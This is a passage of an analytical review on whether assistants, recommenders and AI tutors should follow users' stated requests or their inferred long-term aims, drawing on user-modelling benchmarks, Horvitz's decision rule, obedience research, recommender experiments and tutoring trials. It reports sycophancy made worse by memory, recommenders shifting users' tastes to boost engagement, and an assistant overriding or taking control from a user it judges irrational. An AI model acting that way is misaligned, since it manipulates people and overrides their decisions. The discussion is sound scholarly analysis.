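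Many of the accurate statements were also facts that nobody would dispute, such as where someone worked. Inferring what a person is working towards in life is harder. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that attempts this by grouping clicks into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into long-term goals. It once classed a researcher's messages about ethics paperwork as an effort to build her professional visibility, when she was only doing admin. Users can correct such errors, and the system has to respect the corrections in later rounds.

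Tempo took screenshots on the laptops of 14 people for a week. Before it started, they answered twelve questions about their roles, routines, stresses and priorities, but did not list their goals. Afterwards they rated goals produced by the full system, by a version that lacked their answers, and by a version that also skipped the intermediate steps. For factual accuracy, they rated 79 or 80 per cent of each version's goals positively. But when Sapkota and colleagues asked whether a goal reflected the person's priorities and not just what she had done, 87 per cent of ratings were positive with the answers and 73 per cent without them. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the screenshots were enough to describe what people did, but their answers helped show what mattered to them.

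The self-descriptions also caused mistakes. One participant had to point out that she was not moving into software engineering, and another thought the system had read too much of the questionnaire into mundane actions. Nobody checked whether the goals lasted longer than the week. What participants read may also have persuaded them. One said the version without her answers described her in terms she would never have chosen but should perhaps start using. She may have recognised something true about herself, or the software may have given her a new idea of who she was, and we can't tell which from a rating.

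Most chatbots have less information, since they see only their conversations with the user. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could infer preferences that users had only hinted at, and versions of GPT-5 were right 40 to 55 per cent of the time. The models did worse on preferences that went against stereotypes, which suggests that they partly guessed from what similar people tend to like. They also did worse on preferences that had changed. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tested 54 models on preferences implicit in the daily records of real users, supplemented with synthetic events, and found that even the latest GPT and Claude releases had plenty of room for improvement.

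Changing preferences matter particularly for long-term goals, because people outgrow them. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates six months of conversation in which users mention a life event but not the preference that changed with it. A new father might mention the baby without adding that he no longer wants elaborate recipes. The best of 25 leading models chose the current preference 52.8 per cent of the time, and all of them picked the outdated one more often than chance errors would explain. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding the right passage wasn't the main problem. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

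An assistant can go wrong by applying a correct memory to the wrong request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to. The software may retrieve the preference because both topics involve audio, even though a strong rhythm is unsuitable for sleep. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models paid more attention to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after allowing for length. Memory can also make an assistant more inclined to agree with the user. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a rate of sycophantic failures of 19.3 per cent without memory and between about 37.5 and 44.9 per cent with it. An assistant with a long record of someone's opinions may therefore be worse at telling her something she would accept only on reflection.

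Even a perfectly accurate user model would not determine which of a person's desires an assistant should serve. Shaikh and colleagues note that their system might help someone cancel meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream. The system would have correctly inferred what she wanted, but helped her do something she might regret.

### When a guess is good enough to act on

An assistant can act on a guess without being certain, but how sure it should be depends on what the user stands to gain or lose. Engineers have had a rule for this since 1999, when *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming emails and estimated whether the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut opened the calendar, asked first or did nothing.

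Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A simple version for the student needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that, on reflection, she would rather be guided to the bug than receive the finished fix. Let *G* be what she gains if the assistant guides her and the guess is right, *L* what she loses if it guides her and the guess is wrong, and *c* what a question costs her in time and annoyance. If complying with the request scores 0, then:

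- acting on the guess scores *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- asking first scores *pG* − *c*

The second line assumes that she answers correctly and that the assistant then does what she says. Asking her then yields *G* − *c* if she wants guidance and −*c* if she doesn't.

Asking is better than complying when *pG* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*G*. Acting on the guess is better than asking when (1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*. If the assistant can't ask, it should act on the guess when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

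Suppose that on an ordinary evening with nothing due, *G* = 4, *L* = 6 and *c* = 1. The assistant should comply if *p* is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and 0.83, and guide her without asking only if it is above 0.83. At 11:30 pm, with the assignment due at midnight, wrongly holding back the fix could make her miss the deadline, and asking a question also takes time. If *L* is now 36 and *c* is 3, with *G* still 4, the assistant should comply up to *p* = 0.75 and guide her without asking only if *p* is above about 0.92.

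| Chance that the guess is right | Ordinary evening: act / ask | Best option | Near the deadline: act / ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.0 / −0.2 | Comply | −28.0 / −2.2 | Comply |
| 0.6 | 0.0 / 1.4 | Ask | −12.0 / −0.6 | Comply |
| 0.9 | 3.0 / 2.6 | Act | 0.0 / 0.6 | Ask |

With these illustrative numbers, a guess that is right 60 per cent of the time justifies a question on a free evening but not at 11:30, when the deadline is close. If the assistant guessed right 76 per cent of the time, as Shaikh and colleagues' system did with emails, asking near the deadline would gain her only 0.04 units. Her September instruction might raise *p* well above that, though perhaps not for a night when she could fail the course.

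A user's hurry isn't always a reason to comply. Horvitz observed that a rushed user loses more when software fails to provide a service she wants, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence. This applies if the software is guessing about her urgent task, such as finding the upload page. The student's hurry has the opposite effect because the assistant is guessing about a different aim.

An assistant can also reduce *L* by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the assistant could give the student the complete fix, mark the line that caused the crash and add one sentence offering to go through it on Saturday, which she can ignore if the assistant has misjudged her.

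Shaikh and colleagues used Horvitz's rule to decide when their assistant should offer a suggestion, and had the language model estimate the probabilities, benefits and drawbacks. Too many suggestions still got through. The rule evaluates each interruption separately, but the fifth suggestion in a minute is more annoying than the first, so the researchers added a limit of one per minute. Using one model for all the estimates is also risky, because if its inference about the student is wrong, its estimates of both *p* and *G* will probably be too high. LookOut avoided some of this risk by letting users set the thresholds themselves.

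Later versions of the method consider several interpretations at once. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model assigns a weight to each thing the user might mean, scores a possible answer under every interpretation, and proposes clarifying questions. This suits the student's case because she might want the fix, a hint, or help writing to her lecturer.

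The rule is harder to apply when the assistant doubts her answer. Suppose someone who would want guidance on reflection says so only half the time, because she is tired and the fix is tempting. Asking then scores 0.5*pG* − *c*. It beats complying only above *p* = 0.5, and acting without asking becomes the best option at 0.63 instead of 0.83. So the less an assistant trusts what she says, the more reason it has to skip the question. Supporters of the stated request would object that the calculation counts her "no" as a mistake, when it may be a decision. One answer is to include in *L* the harm of overriding her without asking, which she suffers even when the guess about her aims is correct, but then somebody has to estimate that harm.

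### Obedience when the user model is wrong

All these calculations assume that the assistant knows roughly how reliable it is. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she values but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates her values from the orders so far, then either obeys or does what it thinks would serve her better.

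Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best such robot does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if she never makes a mistake. A robot that always obeys can't do better than its orders, so the more often she errs, the more she eventually gains from one that sometimes disobeys, although her errors also make the robot slower to learn her values.

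Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when the robot is wrong about which things matter to her. They used ten possible actions, each described by features, such as speed or cost, that she might care about. A robot that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that only followed orders.

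Suppose an assistant's model of the student covers only how much she learns and how much free time she has. Her request for a finished fix then looks like a lapse, because it reduces her learning to save ten minutes. If the model also covered her marks and the lecturer's policy on late work, the request would make sense. An assistant that knows too little about a person's reasons will confidently mistake good requests for errors, because its model contains no other explanation. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give robots richer models of what people might care about and, until those models are reliable, make the robots "err on the side of obedience".

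Their simulated person made only random mistakes, a limitation they acknowledge. A student who gives in every night because the deadline is close makes the same mistake each time, so their robot would gradually conclude that she doesn't care about learning, and would obey her because of that misreading. Armstrong and Mindermann draw a more worrying conclusion from the same line of work. A machine that only maximised its estimate of what a person wanted would have a reason to take control away from her whenever she acted irrationally, and perhaps to steer her towards wants that were easier to satisfy.

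Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect when its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own judgment, and checks whether each order, taken on its own, would make sense for someone with values it can represent. If many would not, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original one when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't. A chat assistant could do something similar by following a new user's requests for a few weeks and counting how many its user model can't explain. If it repeatedly can't explain the student's late-night requests, the most likely reason is that her profile lacks her deadlines.

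## What happens when recommenders follow people's aspirations

Recommenders are a good place to test whether serving people's longer-term aims helps them, because a platform can change its ranking for some users and compare them with everyone else. The bus driver gives no instructions when he swipes to the next clip, so the platform has to decide what counts as success. Most platforms rank mainly by what people do, such as how long they watch and what they like or share. Researchers have also tried ranking by what people say they want, or by what they would ideally want.

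### One more chip

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. Her host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would move it out of reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model aims only to make users happy but has to judge what they want from what they do.

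The model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1", which reacts to the current item, and a "system 2", which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
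- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q*, the content's "span", is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants to continue.
- *p*, its "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

While system 2 is interested, the user gains *v̄* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that she would like to stop, but she can leave only when an item fails to grip system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Therefore:

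- expected utility = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)
- expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose *v̄* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. With no moreishness, she watches 5 items and gains 5 units of utility. If the platform raises *p* to 0.75, she watches 8 items and gains only 2 units. At *p* = 5/6 she watches 10 items and gains nothing, and with any further increase she stops coming. Engagement doubles and then drops to zero, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only *p*, the engagement-maximising value always leaves the user with zero utility.

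The platform couldn't tell from session length alone that anything was wrong. If it had instead found content that held system 2's interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.875 and keeping *p* at 0, sessions would also have grown from 5 items to 8, but her utility would have risen to 8.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Gripping videos are often enjoyable, so suppose *v̄* rises with *p* and equals 2 + 0.8*p*. Her utility then climbs from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5, and falls to zero only at about *p* = 0.9. A platform that removed every gripping video would also make her worse off.

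The model assumes a user can judge in advance how much a visit will be worth. Someone who repeatedly expects to watch two clips but watches twenty might keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off.

### Enrichment and temptation

The obvious remedy of recommending whatever is most worthwhile can fail. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) explains why with a story about one of its authors, who joined Netflix when it still sent out DVDs and first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours. The author returned the disc unwatched four months later.

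In their model, each item has two values for a given user. Its enrichment, *u*, is the benefit the user gets from consuming it, and its temptation, *v*, is its immediate appeal. The user can also do something off the platform, which has its own enrichment and temptation. The user chooses the option with the highest score *λu* + (1 − *λ*)*v*, where *λ* is the weight they give to enrichment. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something afterwards than when they choose it, so ratings and choices together can help separate the two values.

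Their recommender tries to maximise the enrichment of what people end up doing, which may differ from what it recommends. Suppose the bus driver has *λ* = 0.25. A Spanish lesson has *u* = 9 and *v* = 1, a travel programme in easy Spanish has *u* = 6 and *v* = 6, and a comedy clip has *u* = 1 and *v* = 9. On his afternoon off, the alternative is to scroll through another app, with *u* = 0 and *v* = 7, which scores 5.25. At one in the morning, the alternative is sleep, with *u* = 10 and *v* = 2, which scores 4.

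| Platform recommends | Score | Enrichment he gets in the afternoon | Enrichment he gets at 1 am |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish lesson | 3 | 0 (he scrolls elsewhere) | 10 (he goes to bed) |
| Travel programme | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Comedy clip | 7 | 1 | 1 |

In the afternoon, the best choice is the travel programme, which is less enriching than the lesson but tempting enough for him to watch. At night, the best choice is the lesson, because he won't watch it. Anwar and colleagues give a similar example, in which an informational video about language models leads a student to go back to revising for an exam. They also allow the platform to recommend nothing, which would be more honest than offering the driver a lesson in the hope that he finds it dull. Offering it for that reason comes close to a silent override.

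The model also implies that an extra suggestion can do harm. If the platform adds the comedy clip to the afternoon list, he picks it over the travel programme and gets 1 unit instead of 6.

In tests on 1,000 simulated users, this recommender beat four simpler ones, including one that always chose the most enriching items and one that followed clicks. When people's alternatives off the platform were poor, even the click-following recommender did better than the purely enriching one, because it kept people away from something worse. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but they had to simulate which films people saw recommended and chose, so they haven't yet shown how real viewers would respond. A platform would also need to know roughly how worthwhile its users' alternatives are, and they suggest using short surveys to find out.

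### Long-term engagement and long-term good

Platforms that aim at the long term often aim for long-term use. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a project involving the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is designed to get users to consume more items per visit and to visit more often. A person or a program compares two histories of user activity and picks the one in which activity grows. A reward model learns from these comparisons and is then used to train the recommender, much as ratings of replies are used to train a chatbot. Xue and colleagues take growing activity as a sign that the user is satisfied.

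The method is sometimes right, but it would give a high score to a man who goes from weekly visits to six a day after his divorce, and a low score to a woman who drops a language app because she now speaks Spanish. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the number of visits is more informative than the number of items per visit. Items per visit can rise because the content is harder to stop consuming, whereas system 2 decides whether to open the app. Even so, the number of visits shows only that a visit seems better than no visit.

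Measuring use for longer can still change a company's decisions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects public evidence following a workshop with 18 participants from industry and academia. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. A month later, they were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active overall. A company that judged either change by a test of two or three weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if it cared only about use.

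### Systems that change what people want

A recommender that plans ahead may also increase engagement by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a woman values each documentary at 5 and each celebrity-gossip video at 3, but after ten gossip videos she is hooked and values every later one at 9. A system that considers only the next video shows her twenty documentaries, worth 100 in total. A system that plans for all twenty videos shows her only gossip, worth 10 × 3 + 10 × 9 = 120. Those twenty gossip videos are worth only 60 by the tastes she started with.

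*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated recommenders that had such an incentive. The simulated users drifted towards tastes that they expected the platform to satisfy, and some tastes made their choices more predictable, which made them easier to engage. A recommender that considered only the next choice scored 5.71 for engagement, and one that planned ahead scored 7.49. When valued by the tastes the users had at the start, the same selections scored 1.99 for the short-sighted recommender and −0.08 for the planner.

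To discourage this, the researchers gave the planner credit for items that users would have valued with their initial tastes and with the tastes they would have developed while seeing random content. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by initial tastes rose to 6.21. The results show that the incentive exists and that a designer can reduce it. How often real platforms act on it remains unknown from this work, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewards changing people's tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less, so a ban on planning wouldn't remove the problem.

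*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes an algorithm that chooses a mix of content to leave a user's initial preferences roughly unchanged, as long as the available content is varied enough. This could protect someone who is happy with her tastes, but it would poorly serve someone who wants to become a reader of Spanish novels, because it would work against the change she hopes for. Carroll and colleagues likewise say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. A recommender that follows aspirations therefore has to distinguish the changes a user asked for from those that merely make her easier to engage, and a record of what she said at the start would help.

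### Recommending what people would ideally read

The most direct test of aspirational recommendation is *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and how much they would "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They then trained models to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles, using only a person's answers about the other 42. The two models often recommended different articles. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

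In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles. Each then received a recommendation based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences or chance. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one from the ten, but everyone read the recommended one so that the researchers could compare reactions. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. The figures are averages on a seven-point scale, except where marked.

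| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

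People who received recommendations based on their aspirations chose them less often and enjoyed them less, but felt they had gained more. They also trusted the service more and were slightly more willing to use it again, though the study didn't track whether they did. Each person judged only one article in a paid survey, so a month of finance tips might feel different.

The experiment also gave people an article they might have skipped at home. On a real platform, people who skip a recommendation get nothing from it. If 1, the bottom of the scale, means no benefit, the ideal article made readers better off by 2.91 points and the actual one by 2.20. Multiplying these by the shares of people who chose to read each article gives 1.16 and 1.14, which are nearly equal. This rough calculation treats the steps on the scale as equal and ignores what people do instead of reading, so it doesn't show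 that the ideal article's advantage disappears. But it shows why Anwar and colleagues count what people consume rather than what a platform recommends.

Khambatta and colleagues modeled people's immediate wants separately, so where the ideal recommendations went against those wants, it was mostly by design rather than by mistake. The loss in immediate appeal was also small. The researchers worked out which articles they would have recommended to people in the training sample. On a 100-point scale, those people had rated the ideal choice about 4 points lower than the actual choice on how much they actually wanted to read it, but almost 15 points higher on how much they ideally wanted to read it.

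### The posts Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. The users then saw all of these posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

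Overall, users rated the posts from Twitter's ranking slightly higher than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). But they rated the ranking's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The posts in Twitter's ranking also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users may have engaged with these posts out of annoyance, which the ranking would have counted as interest. Twitter therefore seems to have misjudged which political posts people wanted to see.

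Other experiments measured usage, which Milli and colleagues did not. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users whom Twitter had long kept on a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. In 2020, semi-chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. So people used the ranked feeds more, although in Milli and colleagues' study they liked the ranked posts hardly any better.

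Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was bound to do better on stated preference because the researchers had built it from those answers. Nobody used the feed, so there is no figure for usage. The selected posts made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the posts ranked highest by Twitter.

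However, the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping posts from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other. A person might say on reflection that she wants to understand her opponents and still answer "no" to each of their posts, so a survey about single posts would be a poor guide to her aspiration. In a variant of the feed, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile posts. This greatly reduced the hostility without giving readers more posts from their own side, but it added the researchers' own aim to the users' ratings.

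### Surveys on working platforms

By early 2024, several platforms had told Cunningham and colleagues that some of the models they used to predict users' survey answers were linked to users staying longer, but the reviewers knew of no clear public evidence of this link. Meta and Kuaishou have since published the results of large tests.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A model learns to predict the answers, and the ranking system promotes videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Meta also reports better retention but gives no number.

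Kuaishou asks viewers more simply, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views and fewer than 2 per cent of people who see it respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate part of the ranking model on these answers so that the far more plentiful clicks wouldn't outweigh them. The new ranking ran for seven days on 5.1 per cent of traffic in two parts of the service. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93 per cent in one and 0.53 per cent in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65 and 1.13 per cent. Watch time rose by 0.56 and 0.46 per cent.

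In both tests, satisfaction and usage rose together, whereas Khambatta and colleagues' participants chose the ideal articles less often. The most likely reason is that Meta and Kuaishou asked about something else. Li and colleagues distinguish their question about the current video from questions about a person's long-term interests or values. The bus driver could truthfully tap "satisfied" under every clip at one in the morning, even if watching them conflicted with a long-term aim.

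These companies had misread what people wanted in the moment, and the surveys helped them correct the mistake. When Meta's older rules classed a video as matching a viewer's interests, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 per cent. Better guesses about immediate wants lead to more viewing, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen if a platform followed aspirations that conflict with those wants.

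The question's wording also affects what a survey can detect. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that people almost always choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. Answers to broader questions, however, hardly change. In 2018, Facebook began to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. In one test, the share of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

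### Worthy films left in the queue

DVD rental companies knew something about their customers' aspirations because customers listed the films they intended to watch. Anwar and colleagues cite *Highbrow films gather dust*, a study by Katherine Milkman and others of the order in which customers of the rental service Quickflix rented and returned DVDs. The films customers put in their queues differed from the ones they watched first, and the study's title suggests that they put off the highbrow ones.

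A subscriber who orders *Lawrence of Arabia* and doesn't watch it may still have wanted to see it. The one in Anwar and colleagues' story chose something easier each evening at home, and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. A streaming service would do better to suggest the film to such a person before a long journey or on a free Sunday. Offering it every night would probably annoy them, and deleting it from their list after four months would lose track of something they really want to see.

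People also act on their aspirations by managing what an algorithm learns about them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that users change their behaviour to shape what they will see later. A man may skip a comedy clip he would enjoy because he doesn't want fifty more tomorrow. If the platform records the skip as dislike, it is wrong about what he would have enjoyed in the moment, but it may give him the feed he wants in the long run.

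Few people use the settings meant for this purpose. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of users adjust their ranking in any way other than by following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes when they had to switch the feature on, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when that was the default. Either many people wanted the feature and never looked for it, or many didn't care enough to change the default. Few users are likely to find an opt-in mode for long-term goals if it is in a settings menu. One platform raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons, which still leave the choice to the user.

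## Whether tutors should withhold answers for the sake of learning

The long-term benefit of tutoring is easier to test than that of a worthy film on a streaming service, because the aim is learning, which an exam taken without help can measure. Researchers can give some students full answers, others only hints and others nothing, and then compare what they can do alone.

### The assistance dilemma

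In 2007 Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on maths programs called Cognitive Tutors, asked how teaching software should balance giving and withholding help so that students learn the most. They called this the *assistance dilemma*. According to McLaren, in *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning*, help lets a student who is really stuck move on, but can also spare her the thinking that would have taught her something. Withholding help makes her think, but can waste her time if she doesn't know what to do next.

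How much help a tutor should give depends partly on what the learner already knows. Worked examples, problems with every step of the solution written out, have helped learners in many experiments. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* notes that they particularly help novices, because they demand less attention and memory than solving a problem does. Someone who already knows the steps usually gains more from solving the problem herself, although experiments don't always find this difference. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* argues that neither direct instruction nor discovery will prove right in general. Researchers have to work out how much help suits a particular goal and state of knowledge.

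Even beginners can be given too much information at once. VanLehn et al. (2007) recount a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to take the next step. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

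Students could settle the dilemma themselves if they judged well when to ask for help, but many don't. In a Cognitive Tutor, a student could click through a series of hints that ended with the answer. Some students clicked straight to the last hint, a habit that Ryan Baker and his colleagues called "gaming the system". Others kept guessing when a hint would have helped. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues describe attempts to improve such habits in real classrooms in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*. Software that commented on poor help-seeking got students to ask for help more sensibly, but it didn't improve their geometry.

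### Full answers, hints and exam scores

Chatbots made it much easier to skip to the answer. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the effect at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised alone and sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

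The classes differed only in the help available during practice. One group had its notes and textbook. A second group could also use GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Group | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
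|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each AI group's figure is the no-AI average plus the tool's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent, but on the exam its users did no better or worse than students who had only a textbook.

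GPT Base users didn't realize they had learned less than others, and GPT Tutor users wrongly believed they had done better on the exam. A company could not have found out how either group did on the exam by asking students to rate their tutor.

GPT Base answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time when Bastani and colleagues sent it its users' most common message, "What is the answer?", for each practice problem. However, its errors of reasoning on a practice problem didn't noticeably lower scores on the matching exam problem, so the researchers attribute most of the loss to students using the chatbot as a "crutch". But GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, had both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

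Accurate answers can do harm too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some online participants GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved fraction problems. The assistant had been supplied with every solution, and the researchers removed it without warning after 11 or 12 problems. In the second experiment (585 people in the final analysis), those who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, against 77 per cent for those who never had it. The gap was wider in the first experiment, 57 per cent against 74, but the researchers had excluded more weak participants from the group without AI, which probably exaggerated the difference. AI users in that experiment also skipped more problems afterwards (20 per cent against 11). In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was smaller and could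 have been due to chance.

Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. The 27 per cent who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about as many as people without AI. The two groups had done similarly well on a pretest, but they chose their own way of working, so the comparison doesn't prove that hints protected anyone. Participants also had no reason to learn fractions, as their pay didn't depend on their answers.

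A chess trial isolated the effect of letting students ask for solutions. Poulidis's *Research platform overview* describes 12 weeks of training for more than 200 chess-club students. Everyone got the same automatic tips, and one group could also request help that revealed the solution. Knowledge at Wharton reports that performance improved by 30 per cent in the group that could request help and by 64 per cent in the group that could not. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the students with on-demand help knew they relied on it too much but used it more and more. Warning them about overreliance would probably have had little effect.

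### When a full answer teaches

Seeing a solution doesn't always prevent learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, tested ChatGPT's worked solutions as help with maths exercises. Learners who received them gained 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who got no help.

Open access to a chatbot can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Some could use any AI tool, and the rest could use none. Both groups took a test without AI immediately afterwards. The students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3 per cent, and they were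 still 5.1 points ahead a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. More of them also broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

About half of the AI users mostly asked for explanations, while a third had the chatbot draft text for them. The first group kept its gains on the test a week later. The second group had written better essays with AI but lost that advantage when they had to write without it.

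These results conflict less with the Turkish ones than they seem to. The undergraduates were tested on carbon capture, and having a chatbot draft a paragraph left them more time to read about it. The Turkish exam tested whether students could solve problems, which GPT Base had done for them during practice. Debugging is more like the Turkish case. Contractor and Reyes mention a study by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant and then did substantially worse on a test without it.

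It may also matter whether the answer comes before or after the learner's own attempt. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data-science students wrote hints for programs that contained mistakes. Among students with similar prior knowledge, those who saw an AI-written hint immediately averaged 4.75 on a later test, those who saw one only after writing their own averaged 5.67, and those who never saw one averaged 5.70. Each group had only 15 to 20 students, so even this ordering is uncertain, and the students who saw the AI's hint after writing their own also spent longer on the task.

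### Whether withholding tutors raise scores

The GPT Tutor group's exam scores suggest that even a harmless tutor may not be worth the trouble. Later trials have been more encouraging, but most compare an AI tutor with ordinary lessons or web searches, not with an AI that gives answers.

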